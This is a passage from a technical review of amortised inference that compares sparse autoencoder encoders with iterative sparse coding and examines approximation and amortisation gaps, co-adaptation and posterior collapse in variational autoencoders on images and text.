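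The gap can affect the dictionary through the learning step, which changes each element in proportion to its weight times the reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary above is exactly right, but an encoder codes the input d₁ as (1, 0.6, 0), its projections onto the three elements. The reconstruction is then (1.36, 0.48) and the error is (−0.36, −0.48). A learning step of size 0.1 moves d₁ from its correct value of (1, 0) to (0.964, −0.048). With the right code, the error is zero and the dictionary doesn't change.

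### Worse codes or a worse dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues tested the two effects on synthetic data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, compressed into 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between learned and true features after matching them, where 1 is perfect. Two of their experiments measured the inference gap alone. When they trained encoders on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the linear-and-threshold encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher, and optimising each code individually, starting from the autoencoder's output, scored highest.

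When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the rest. Optimising the codes at test time with the autoencoder's dictionary worked about as well as using the autoencoder's own encoder. Sparse coding and the hidden-layer encoder both learned dictionaries that scored about 10% higher than the autoencoder's, so the autoencoder's simple encoder had made both dictionary learning and inference worse.

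In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the failure to recover the codes to the dictionary. They froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a faster form of ISTA. This did not meaningfully improve recovery, because many dictionary elements pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly (a score of at least 0.95) for up to 10,000 features.

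Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, made a similar replacement across a range of dictionary sizes, which shows how these results fit together. Each synthetic activation had 768 entries and about 60 active features. The table gives the similarity between the learned and true dictionaries, followed by the correlation between the recovered and true codes with the trained encoder and with FISTA on the same dictionary.

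| Autoencoder | Elements | Dictionary similarity | Codes from the encoder | Codes from FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| Threshold | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| Threshold | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| Threshold | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
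| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Optimising the codes removed most of the error when the dictionary was nearly correct, because most of the error was in the codes, but it helped very little when the dictionary was bad. The top rows also show that a simple encoder can learn a good dictionary from mediocre codes if the problem is easy enough.

### Optimising the codes during training

Replacing the encoder after training cannot show whether the encoder caused the bad dictionary. Testing that requires training with better inference from the start, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues did by running FISTA on every input and then updating the dictionary. With 100 features, recovery rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples, while more data did not close the gap for the autoencoders. With 10,000 features, however, recovery fell to about 0.3, even though inference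 was close to exact for the current dictionary.

Choi and colleagues also ran FISTA throughout training, with two additions. After FISTA has chosen the active elements, their method refits the weights without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty shrinks even an exact solution. If the only active element has a true weight of 1 and λ is 0.1, the optimal code is 0.9, and this error carries over into the dictionary update. Their method also penalises elements that are active together and nearly parallel. The method recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including the ones where the autoencoders in the table collapsed.

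The additions were essential on a real language model. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 elements on activations from Pythia-160M. With FISTA alone, 9,767 elements were never active and the reconstruction explained 69% of the variance. Refitting left no inactive elements and raised the variance explained to 92%. The usual objective was therefore part of the problem, and optimising it better was not enough.

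Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real model, so Choi and colleagues measured whether training runs from different random starts found the same one. On the synthetic data, this agreement closely tracked true recovery. Across four language and vision models, their dictionaries agreed 17.6% better than the average of six autoencoder designs and 1.9% better than the best of them. For the codes, the margins were 35.9% and 13.3%. Their features were no more useful for detecting concepts in text, as tested by sparse probing, which trains a classifier on one or a few features. With five features from Pythia-160M, the classifier scored 0.78 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.80 for the best autoencoders.

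Other work on real activations is just as mixed:

- On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues compared three methods by asking GPT-4o to describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The median score was 0.83 for an autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder and about 0.6 for both a standard one and per-input optimisation. They suspect that they had trained the last method poorly.
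- On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' dictionary trained with FISTA beat a TopK autoencoder on all eight probing datasets, averaging 95.79% against 94.63%. A classifier on the raw activations scored 95.62%, which leaves little room for either method to show an advantage.
- Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained an encoder that picks one element at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. According to Vafaii and colleagues, it reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better than standard encoders but did worse on probing, and Chanin advised against it as a first choice.
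- Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a compromise with separate encoders for groups of features. Vafaii and colleagues report that on Gemma this eliminated inactive features but lowered probing scores.

The O'Neill result has another possible explanation. Some researchers keep the encoder simple because a powerful one might compute features that the language model never uses. A feature that GPT-4o can describe easily could be one of these.

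The largest gains on a language model come from BeFOND, a method by Vafaii and colleagues that changes both inference and learning. Instead of using an encoder, it repeatedly updates the probability that each feature is on, and overlapping features suppress one another. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active, so a feature that appears in one input in 10,000 learns a hundred times more slowly than one that appears in one in 100. BeFOND's learning rule rescales the updates to remove most of this difference.

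On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 elements, BeFOND scored 78.9% on probing with a single feature, against 77.4% for the best autoencoder trained on the same 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On a test of whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity without changing the others, it scored 0.827 against 0.748. After about 6 million tokens, it matched the probing score of Google's published autoencoders, which had trained on 8 billion. Vafaii and colleagues also trained a model with iterative inference and a conventional learning rule, which scored 75.1% and 0.685. It did worse than the autoencoders on both tests, so iterative inference alone does not explain BeFOND's lead.

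The simple encoder still has the advantage of needing less computation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects elements and then solves for their best weights. For one design with a very sparse dictionary, about 82% of the elements the two methods selected were the same, and pursuit lowered the relative error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much computation. For an ordinary dense dictionary, pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

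## Variational autoencoders on images

The encoder of a variational autoencoder returns a probability distribution over codes for each input, whereas that of a sparse autoencoder returns a single code. Maximizing the variational bound can therefore train the encoder together with the generative model. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) presented this design, and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) presented much the same method within weeks.

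### One bound for two networks

In a typical model of small black-and-white images, z is a list of 50 numbers, and the prior draws each one independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder is a neural network that turns z into a probability for each pixel of being white. The encoder is another network, which turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 50 numbers. The variational bound can then be written as

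bound = E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. The KL term penalises the encoder for departing from the prior. For Gaussians, this penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) for each latent variable, so a variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds 0.82 nats to it.

The reparameterisation trick is to write a sample as mean plus standard deviation times noise, z = μ + σε. Suppose ε is 0.6, so z = 1.3, and log p(x | z) rises at a rate of 2 as z increases from there. The reconstruction term then rises at a rate of 2 as μ increases and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 as σ increases. The chain rule carries these rates back to the encoder's weights, so one backward pass gives gradients for both networks.

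Training the encoder and decoder together is efficient, but it gives up the separate inference step of EM. Each training step updates both networks slightly, and the decoder learns from whatever codes the encoder currently produces, so the two can co-adapt.

### Measuring the two gaps

Cremer and colleagues first measured these effects in variational autoencoders trained on three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and they reduced each colour channel of each pixel to on or off. For a sample of images, they needed three numbers: the log-likelihood, the bound with the best distribution in the encoder's family, and the bound with the distribution the encoder actually returned.

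The log-likelihood was taken to be the larger of two estimates, both of which tend to fall below the true value. The first was the importance-weighted estimate, with 5,000 draws from the encoder's distribution. The second was annealed importance sampling, which starts with draws from the prior and moves them gradually towards the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions, keeping a weight for each draw. Annealed importance sampling does not use the encoder, so the encoder's errors do not affect it.

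They checked the annealed estimate on images generated by the model. For such an image, the z that produced it is an exact sample from the posterior, and running the procedure backwards from that z gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood. This bound agreed with the lower bound from the annealed estimate to within 0.1 nats on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models and 1 nat on CIFAR. The check supports the estimates on real images only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones.

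To find the best distribution for an image, they ignored the encoder, started from the prior's mean and variance, and adjusted these by gradient steps on the bound. They stopped once the bound's average over 100 steps had failed to improve ten times in a row. This is slow, so they did it for only 1,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR.

They also trained each model with a more flexible family, based on a normalising flow. A flow takes a sample from a simple distribution, splits its entries into two groups, and rescales and shifts each group by amounts that a network computes from the other. Every step is reversible, so the density of the result can still be computed, but the resulting distribution can be curved or have several peaks. Their version adds auxiliary random variables to z before applying the flow.

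The table gives the results in nats per image. The right-hand column shows how far the bound is below the log-likelihood when the best independent Gaussian for each image replaces the encoder's output.

| Images | Family used in training | Log-likelihood | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Gap with the best Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | −89.80 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
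| MNIST | Flexible | −88.94 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 24.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | −97.47 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | −97.41 | 1.69 | 4.66 | 35.05 |
| CIFAR, binarised | Gaussian | −816.9 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 14.75 |
| CIFAR, binarised | Flexible | −820.56 | 1.60 | 42.12 | 41.06 |

With Gaussian encoders, amortisation accounted for just under half of the inference gap on MNIST, 58% on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on CIFAR. Most earlier work had tried to improve the family of distributions, but these results suggest that the encoder was the larger source of error, especially on harder images.

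### The decoder adapts to its encoder

The right-hand column is evidence of co-adaptation. On MNIST, the best Gaussian falls 1.43 nats short when the decoder was trained with Gaussians and 24.60 nats short when it was trained with the flexible family. The architecture and data are the same, so the difference comes from what the decoder learned. A decoder trained with Gaussian encoders learns nearly Gaussian posteriors.

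The approximation gap of a finished model is a poor measure of how well Gaussians suit the problem, because the decoder changes during training to make the gap small. The 1.43-nat gap was measured after this change.

A larger decoder has more room to find parameters that fit the images well and also give simple posteriors. When Cremer and colleagues trained MNIST decoders with 0, 2 and 4 hidden layers, the approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.83 to 1.63 nats, while the log-likelihood rose from −100.52 to −84.78 to −82.19.

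### What co-adaptation cost

A distorted posterior matters less if the decoder still describes the images equally well, and here the decoder's fit suffered little. The decoder trained with the flexible family had a log-likelihood 0.86 nats higher than the one trained with Gaussians on MNIST, and 0.06 nats higher on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR, the decoder trained with Gaussians was better by 3.66 nats, but a sample of 100 images is weak evidence about which family is better in general.

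Besides relying on small samples, these comparisons use training images, so they measure how well each decoder fitted its data, not how it would do on new images. They also compare one approximation with another. The encoders used to train the two decoders had amortisation gaps of similar size, so any harm the gaps did to both decoders would not show up in the difference between them.

They also repeated the training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with encoders that had 500 units per layer instead of 200, leaving the decoders' architecture unchanged. On Fashion-MNIST, the amortisation gap for the Gaussian model fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. The log-likelihood rose by 1.48 nats for the Gaussian model and 1.23 for the flexible one. On MNIST the log-likelihood hardly changed, rising by 0.19 nats for the Gaussian model and falling by 0.05 for the flexible one. On Fashion-MNIST, then, a larger encoder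 improved the decoder's fit far more than a more flexible family did, which suggests that amortisation error had been limiting that fit.

The training schedule had the largest effect. In their main experiments, Cremer and colleagues multiplied the log q term of the bound by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 over the first 400 passes through the data. While the factor is 0, the bound does not penalize the encoder for concentrating on the single most probable z. Without this schedule, the log-likelihood on Fashion-MNIST was about 5 nats worse for both families (−102.56 and −102.88). The decoder trained with the flexible family also had nearly Gaussian posteriors, and the bound from the best Gaussian was only 2.92 nats below its log-likelihood, compared with 35.05 with the schedule. On MNIST the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.6 nats.

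This harm differs from the one in the invented example, where the bound itself favoured the worse of models A and B. Here the bound was also lower without the schedule, by 2 to 3 nats on Fashion-MNIST, so training had reached a poor solution. Training can go wrong early through posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every input and the decoder learns to ignore z. This problem is much more common with text.

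### An encoder with too little capacity

Co-adaptation makes it hard to compare encoders, because each one comes with its own decoder. Cremer and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on MNIST, discarding its encoder and fixing its decoder. They then trained new encoders with no hidden layers, which could compute only linear functions of the image. The log-likelihood was −84.70 with every encoder, because the decoder never changed.

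| Family returned by the linear encoder | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.91 | 43.22 |
| Flow with auxiliary variables | 0.78 | 13.10 |
| Flow | 0.43 | 12.86 |

The flows reduced the approximation gap by at most 1.5 nats and the amortisation gap by about 30. A flow contains its own networks, which partly made up for the linear encoder's limited capacity. Studies that replaced Gaussians with flows and attributed the improvement to more realistic posterior shapes may therefore have measured the benefit of a larger encoder.

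Another way to give an encoder more capacity is to let it improve its answer over several steps, as Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) did in *Iterative Amortized Inference*. At each step, their network receives the current mean and variance and the gradient of the bound with respect to them, and returns a new mean and variance. For the mean, this gradient is the reconstruction error, carried back through the decoder, minus the distance from the prior. The network learns how far to move, whereas an ordinary optimiser needs someone to choose a step size. Marino and colleagues also show that, for models with Gaussian latent variables, a standard encoder is equivalent to one step of this procedure.

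On validation images from MNIST, the learned procedure reached better answers in fewer steps than conventional optimisers did, and it stayed stable for hundreds of steps after training with 16. It also led to better models:

| Images and model | Standard encoder | Iterative encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of latent variables (nats) | 84.14 | 83.84 |
| MNIST, several layers (nats) | 82.63 | 82.46 |
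| CIFAR-10, one layer (bits per colour value) | 5.823 | 5.64 |
| CIFAR-10, several layers (bits per colour value) | 5.565 | 5.456 |

The figures are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The gain on MNIST is only 0.2 to 0.3 nats. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the one-layer model's gain of 0.183 bits per value comes to roughly 390 nats per image, though these full-colour images take many more bits to describe than the binarised ones. Some of the improvement may come from the measurement, because Marino and colleagues estimated the log-likelihood with 5,000 importance-weighted samples, and that estimate gets tighter as the approximate posterior improves. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the decoder. Semi-amortised training, a related approach, runs ordinary gradient steps starting from the encoder's output.

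Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, tried to get a similar benefit without the extra steps. They start with a trained encoder and add a second network, which reads the image and adjusts the encoder's weights for that image alone. They first tested the method on artificial data with two latent variables and three observed quantities, and fixed the decoder to the true one so that any change in the bound was a change in the inference gap. The bound rose from −7.83 with the ordinary encoder to −6.36 with the new method. Extra parameters explain only part of this gain, because an ordinary encoder with the same total number of parameters as the new method, 68, reached −6.84, and matching the new method took an ordinary encoder with about 116.

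On MNIST, Pollastro and colleagues' method raised the average bound on test images from −79.42 to −78.68. The decoder kept training in this experiment, and they report only the bound, so the 0.74-nat gain could come from a smaller inference gap, a better decoder or both.

### When a limited encoder helps

A more powerful encoder can also overfit. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps on Fashion-MNIST during training, using 100 training images and 100 validation images. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, so the posteriors for new images were about as close to Gaussian. The amortisation gap was larger on the validation images, and in every model the encoder overfitted more than the decoder did. A model with a larger encoder and a model with a flow reached similar log-likelihoods on the validation images, but the bound was clearly lower for the larger encoder. This overfitting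 matters to someone who relies on the encoder's output for new images, but not to someone who can refit the distribution for each one.

In those experiments, the encoder's overfitting did not seem to harm the decoder. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Amortized Inference Regularization*. On MNIST, their model with a larger encoder had a test log-likelihood of −87.43 nats, compared with −86.93 for the ordinary model, and its inference gap on test images grew from 8.54 to 11.32. They argue that restricting the encoder can help by preventing the decoder from overfitting.

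Maximising the log-likelihood on a small training set leads to overfitting, which statisticians usually counter by subtracting a penalty. The variational bound already includes a penalty, since it equals the log-likelihood minus the inference gap. If the encoder must be smooth, so that similar images get similar codes, this penalty favours decoders under which similar images have similar posteriors.

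Smoother encoders should produce smoother decoders. With the encoder fixed and a decoder of unlimited capacity, the best output for a given z is a weighted average of the training images. Each image's weight depends on how much probability the encoder gives to z for that image, relative to the others. A sharp encoder gives almost all the weight to one image, which the decoder memorises, while a smooth encoder spreads the weight over several similar images, which the decoder blends.

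One of their methods adds random noise to the image before the encoder reads it, while the decoder still models the clean image. The table shows test log-likelihoods for a version that applies noise in half of the penalty. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and the Caltech images are silhouettes of objects. The two right-hand columns are for models trained on the importance-weighted bound with 64 samples, which is closer to maximising the log-likelihood.

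| Images | Ordinary encoder | Noise added | Ordinary, 64 samples | Noise added, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −86.93 | −86.46 | −86.06 | −85.55 |
| Omniglot | −110.32 | −109.31 | −107.31 | −106.02 |
| Caltech silhouettes | −109.14 | −108.64 | −108.89 | −106.94 |

Adding noise improved the test log-likelihood every time, by 0.5 to 2 nats. Too much noise made the models underfit, so Shu and colleagues chose the amount using validation data. They had picked datasets with few training examples, where overfitting is a serious risk, so the benefit would probably shrink with more data.

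The same table shows that approximate inference still hurt the ordinary model. Moving from one sample to 64 improved its results on test images by 0.87 nats for MNIST, 3.01 for Omniglot and 0.25 for the silhouettes. The decoder can therefore benefit from both a smoother encoder and more accurate inference. An ordinary encoder's errors are unlikely to be the ideal penalty, since nobody chose them for that purpose, and the bias they introduce matters more when someone wants to interpret the model's parameters.

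### An encoder that receives only part of the input

A larger encoder or a richer variational family cannot help if the encoder lacks information that the posterior depends on. This happens often in models of sequences. For example, a model of a drone's positions over time might have a latent state at each moment. Later positions carry information about the current state, so the true posterior depends on the whole sequence. But many designs give the encoder only the observations so far, often because the system will have to estimate its state in real time.

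Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call the resulting loss the conditioning gap. Sequences with the same past and different futures have different posteriors, but the encoder must return the same distribution for all of them. One might expect it to return the average of those posteriors, which is the correct belief for someone who knows only the past. Training on the bound instead gives

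q(z) ∝ exp( average over futures of log p(z | past, future) )

This averages the logarithms, so it behaves like a product. If one likely future makes a value of z nearly impossible, that value gets almost no probability, even if the other futures make it likely.

Suppose two futures are equally likely, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on −3 under one and on +3 under the other, both with standard deviation 0.5. The correct belief given the past has two peaks, but the formula gives a single Gaussian centred on 0, where neither posterior has appreciable weight, and the average gap is 18 nats. In the earlier two-peak example, a Gaussian could cover one peak and lose only 0.7 nats, because both peaks belonged to the same posterior. Here, a distribution on one peak would fit half of the sequences very badly. The formula already assumes that the encoder can return any distribution, so a more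 flexible one would not reduce the gap.

The damage reaches the generative model too. Bayer and colleagues use an example with one observed number x and one latent number z. The data have mean 0 and variance 1. The model draws z from a standard Gaussian and then x from a Gaussian with mean az and variance 0.1, where a is the only parameter. The likelihood is highest at a² = 0.9, which reproduces the variance of the data. Now suppose that the encoder receives nothing, so it must return the same distribution for every x. With the best such distribution, the average bound works out as

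bound = −4.77 − ½ log(1 + 10a²)

which is highest at a = 0. Training on the bound therefore picks a model that ignores its latent variable. Its average log-likelihood is −4.77, compared with −1.42 for the best model, even though the encoder's family contains the exact posterior.

One experiment on images treated each MNIST digit as a sequence of rows from top to bottom. The first few rows of a 3, an 8, a 9 and a 0 can look alike, so later rows carry a lot of information. The evidence lower bound was −98.99 nats with an encoder that received only the rows so far and −88.45 with one that received the whole image. This difference of 10.5 nats includes the inference gap as well as any harm to the model. The models were then compared without their encoders by running a digit classifier on 10,000 images generated from each. The real digits are spread almost evenly over the ten classes, with a KL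 divergence of 0.002 from a uniform distribution. The divergence was 0.015 for the model trained with the full encoder and 0.098 for the other, which produced the right frequencies only for 1 and 3.

On the drone data, they compared an encoder that received the whole sequence with one that received only past observations, apart from seeing the first seven at the start. The bound on test flights was 2.41 for the full encoder and 2.13 for the restricted one. They then discarded both encoders, estimated the drone's state with a standard method that uses only the generative model, and predicted the rest of the flight. The model trained with the full encoder gave higher probability to the true final position in almost every case. On traffic speeds at a point near Seattle, seeing the first seven observations at the start was enough. The encoder that did so scored −2.75 on test data, compared with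 −2.78 for the full encoder and −2.97 for one that saw only past observations.

Several earlier studies had found almost no benefit from giving the encoder the whole sequence. Bayer and colleagues suggest that those studies used data on which leaving out observations does unusually little harm. The resulting gap vanishes if the missing observations add no information about the latent state, which is roughly true when the current observation already reveals the state or when the state evolves without randomness. Many simulated environments for training robots have deterministic dynamics.

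### A decoder held back by a Gaussian encoder

*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) gives a simple example in which the decoder could have learned the true relationship between z and x but did not. The data come from drawing z from a standard Gaussian and setting x to z² plus a little noise. An observation of 4 could have come from a z near 2 or −2, so its posterior has two peaks. The decoder is a cubic polynomial in z, so it can represent z² exactly.

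With the true rule, a Gaussian encoder loses about 0.7 nats whenever x is large enough to separate the posterior's two peaks, as in the earlier example. A linear decoder has an exactly Gaussian posterior, so the encoder loses nothing. Training with a Gaussian encoder produced a mostly linear decoder. A linear decoder generates values of x in a symmetric bell shape, but the real values pile up near 0 and have a long tail on one side.

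Premkumar and Lucioni wanted to replace the Gaussian encoder with a diffusion model, which can represent much more complicated distributions. Diffusion models that generate images avoid co-adaptation by fixing the inference process in advance. Their latent variables are noisy copies of the image, and the copy at a given noise level is

noisy copy = √ᾱ × image + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. Inference only requires adding noise, so there is no encoder to train and no encoder error that changes during training. The model learns to reverse the process in many small steps, each of which removes a little noise. As in the sleep phase of wake-sleep, the right answers are known by construction, but the examples start from real images instead of the model's own samples. The model still has to fit the inference process, but a long chain of small Gaussian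 steps can build a complicated distribution, so this is much less restrictive than fitting a single Gaussian. The disadvantage is that the latent variables are just degraded images, with as many entries as the original, and not a compact description.

Using a diffusion model as an encoder of compact codes brings the moving target back, because the right posterior changes whenever the decoder does. Premkumar and Lucioni deal with this by alternating, as EM does. For each image, the encoder proposes a code z, and about ten small random steps then move it towards the decoder's true posterior:

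z ← z + step × ( −z + gradient of log p(x | z) ) + noise

The term −z, which comes from the prior, pulls the code towards 0, while the gradient pulls it towards values that explain the image. The improved codes serve as training examples for the encoder and then for the decoder. If the encoder lags behind the decoder, the random steps partly compensate.

Training with the diffusion encoder was stable on four image collections, but the ordinary variational autoencoder reconstructed images slightly more accurately for a given amount of information in the code. Premkumar and Lucioni suggest that part of the difference may come from their measure of information, which can only overstate the true amount, and that learning from samples may add some error.

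Premkumar and Lucioni also went back to the example with z². The new decoder used more of the quadratic term, and its posteriors were nearly symmetric around 0, as they should be. But the distributions the encoder learned were still roughly Gaussian, even though a diffusion model could have represented both peaks. They do not know why, and they ask whether Gaussian encoders might be a natural outcome more generally. At least in this example, a more flexible encoder was not enough to recover the true model.

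## Variational autoencoders on text

On images, decoders that adapted to their encoders still described the data about as well. On text, the decoder can adapt so far that it stops using the latent variable. Text decoders are usually autoregressive: they predict each word from the words before it. The work below usually uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory along the sentence. Such a decoder can model language well without a latent variable, and training often produces one that ignores it.

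In posterior collapse, the true posterior and the inference network's output both equal the prior for every text, so a text gives no information about its z. The KL penalty in the bound is then zero, and the inference gap is also zero because the network's output matches the true posterior.

Under the variational bound, a strong decoder gains little from using the latent variable z. Suppose half of all texts are questions and z records whether a text is one. Encoding this in z adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL penalty. Conditioning on z reduces the reconstruction loss of a decoder that already models text perfectly by exactly 0.69 nats, so the bound doesn't improve. If the inference network sometimes misclassifies a text, using z lowers the bound. Real decoders are imperfect, so z can help, but only a little.

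### An inference network that lags behind

In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) attribute posterior collapse to the early stages of training. At the start, z and x are nearly independent under both the model and the inference network. The gradient of the log-likelihood then pushes the model to use z, which moves the true posterior away from the prior, but the inference network still returns roughly the prior for every text. This creates an inference gap, which the model can close by ignoring z again.

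The pull is strong because, when the network returns the prior, the bound is the average of log p(x | z) over values of z unrelated to x. For any fixed z, the decoder is an ordinary language model, and an average over such models cannot beat the best of them. So until the network's output moves away from the prior, using z cannot raise the bound above what a decoder without z could reach. Bayer and colleagues' encoder that received no input was always in this position. A text encoder is in it only for a while, but the decoder may meanwhile settle into parameters that predict well without z, and He and colleagues argue that gradient steps cannot easily leave that state.

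"Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders" tracks posterior collapse on synthetic data. An LSTM with a two-dimensional latent variable generated 20,000 sequences of ten symbols, and a smaller variational autoencoder with a scalar z was trained on them. Because z is a scalar, the true posterior can be calculated on a fine grid. The paper plots 500 validation sequences as points, with the mean of the true posterior on the horizontal axis and the mean from the inference network on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if inference is accurate and all sit at the origin if the posterior has collapsed.

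The points began at the origin, then spread out along a horizontal line, so the true posterior had moved for many sequences while the network's outputs had not. They then drifted back to the origin, where training converged. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* and saw the same horizontal spread.

### Letting the network catch up

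The plots show that lag precedes collapse, but not that it causes it. Stronger evidence comes from removing the lag. He and colleagues kept the model, the inference network and the bound, and changed only the order of the updates:

1. Update the inference network alone, on one random batch after another, until the bound has stopped improving for ten updates. This usually takes 30 to 100 updates.
2. Update the generative model once, with the inference network fixed.
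3. After each pass through the data, estimate the mutual information between x and z on validation texts.
4. When the mutual information stops rising, usually within five passes, return to ordinary training.

The mutual information measures how much the network's answer depends on the text:

mutual information = average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

q(z) is the mixture of the network's output distributions over all texts. The subtraction matters because a network that returned a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1 for every text would have a KL penalty of 4.5 nats but a mutual information of zero. The method can stop early because the inference gap pulls towards the prior only while the network's output or the true posterior is close to the prior.

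On the synthetic data, the points now ended up along the diagonal. Next, He and colleagues tested the method on questions and answers from Yahoo, reviews from Yelp, and the handwritten characters of Omniglot, for which the decoder predicts each pixel from earlier ones. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on held-out data in nats, with the KL penalty in brackets. Annealing raises the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. Semi-amortised training refines each of the inference network's outputs with gradient steps.

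| Training | Yahoo | Yelp | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 328.0 | 358.1 | 89.73 |
| Ordinary | 329.0 (0.0) | 358.3 (0.0) | 89.41 (1.51) |
| Ordinary, annealed | 328.6 (0.0) | 357.9 (0.0) | 89.21 (1.97) |
| Semi-amortised | 329.2 (0.1) | 357.8 (0.3) | 89.29 (2.55) |
| Semi-amortised, annealed | 327.2 (5.2) | 355.9 (2.8) | 89.07 (3.32) |
| Extra inference updates | 328.2 (5.6) | 356.9 (3.4) | 89.05 (2.51) |
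| Extra inference updates, annealed | 326.7 (5.7) | 355.9 (3.8) | 89.11 (2.36) |

Ordinary training collapsed completely on both text collections, and the extra updates prevented this with or without annealing. With annealing, the extra updates improved likelihood only slightly over the plain language model, by 1.3 nats on Yahoo, where a text has about 80 tokens, and by 2.2 on Yelp. On Omniglot, no method collapsed completely, and the likelihoods of all the methods were within 0.4 nats of one another.

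The method took 11.8 hours on Yahoo (2.2 times as long as ordinary training), 21.4 on Yelp (3.7 times) and 9.4 on Omniglot (2.2 times). Semi-amortised training took 53.0, 59.4 and 65.1 hours on the same datasets.

Without annealing, the Yahoo results are a real case of the choice between the invented models A and B, in which the bound favoured the worse model:

| Yahoo, no annealing | Log-likelihood | Inference gap | Variational bound |
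|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −329.0 | 0.1 | −329.1 |
| Extra inference updates | −328.2 | 1.6 | −329.8 |

The collapsed model has a better bound but a worse likelihood. Judged by the bound, then, collapse was not just the poor local optimum that He and colleagues describe. On Yelp, however, the extra updates improved both the bound and the likelihood, and on Yahoo with annealing they gave a better bound than the collapsed model's (−328.4 against −328.8). So there are solutions that use z and have a higher bound, but ordinary training does not reach them.

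Some smaller experiments support the explanation. On Yelp, ten inference updates per model update gave a KL penalty of 1.1 nats, 30 gave 3.6 and 50 gave 4.2, so collapse lessened as the inference network had more updates to catch up. Raising only the inference network's learning rate did not work. The model still collapsed at up to six times the decoder's rate, and the KL penalty exploded at eight times or more.

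Annealing over 100,000 updates or more also prevented collapse, but the likelihoods were about a nat worse than with extra updates plus ordinary annealing. Permanently weakening the KL penalty kept z in use but worsened the likelihood more. With a weight of 0.2, the KL term on Yahoo reached 19.1 nats and the negative log-likelihood rose to 332.2, worse than the collapsed model's. Taken together, the inference network's distributions over z were far from the prior, so the decoder had learned from values of z that the prior rarely produces.

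### Refining each answer during training

*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) had already avoided collapse by improving inference separately for each text. The network outputs a mean and variance, and 10 or 20 gradient steps then adjust them to raise the bound for that text. The refined values are used to train the decoder, and the gradient also passes back through the refinement steps to the network, which learns to output starting points that refine well. The whole system is again trained together, with gradient ascent in place of belief propagation.

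They first tested inference alone, on synthetic sequences from a known model that they held fixed. The true negative log-likelihood was about 19.63 nats. An ordinary inference network gave a negative bound of 21.77 and the semi-amortised one 20.13, so refinement cut the gap from about 2.1 nats to 0.5.

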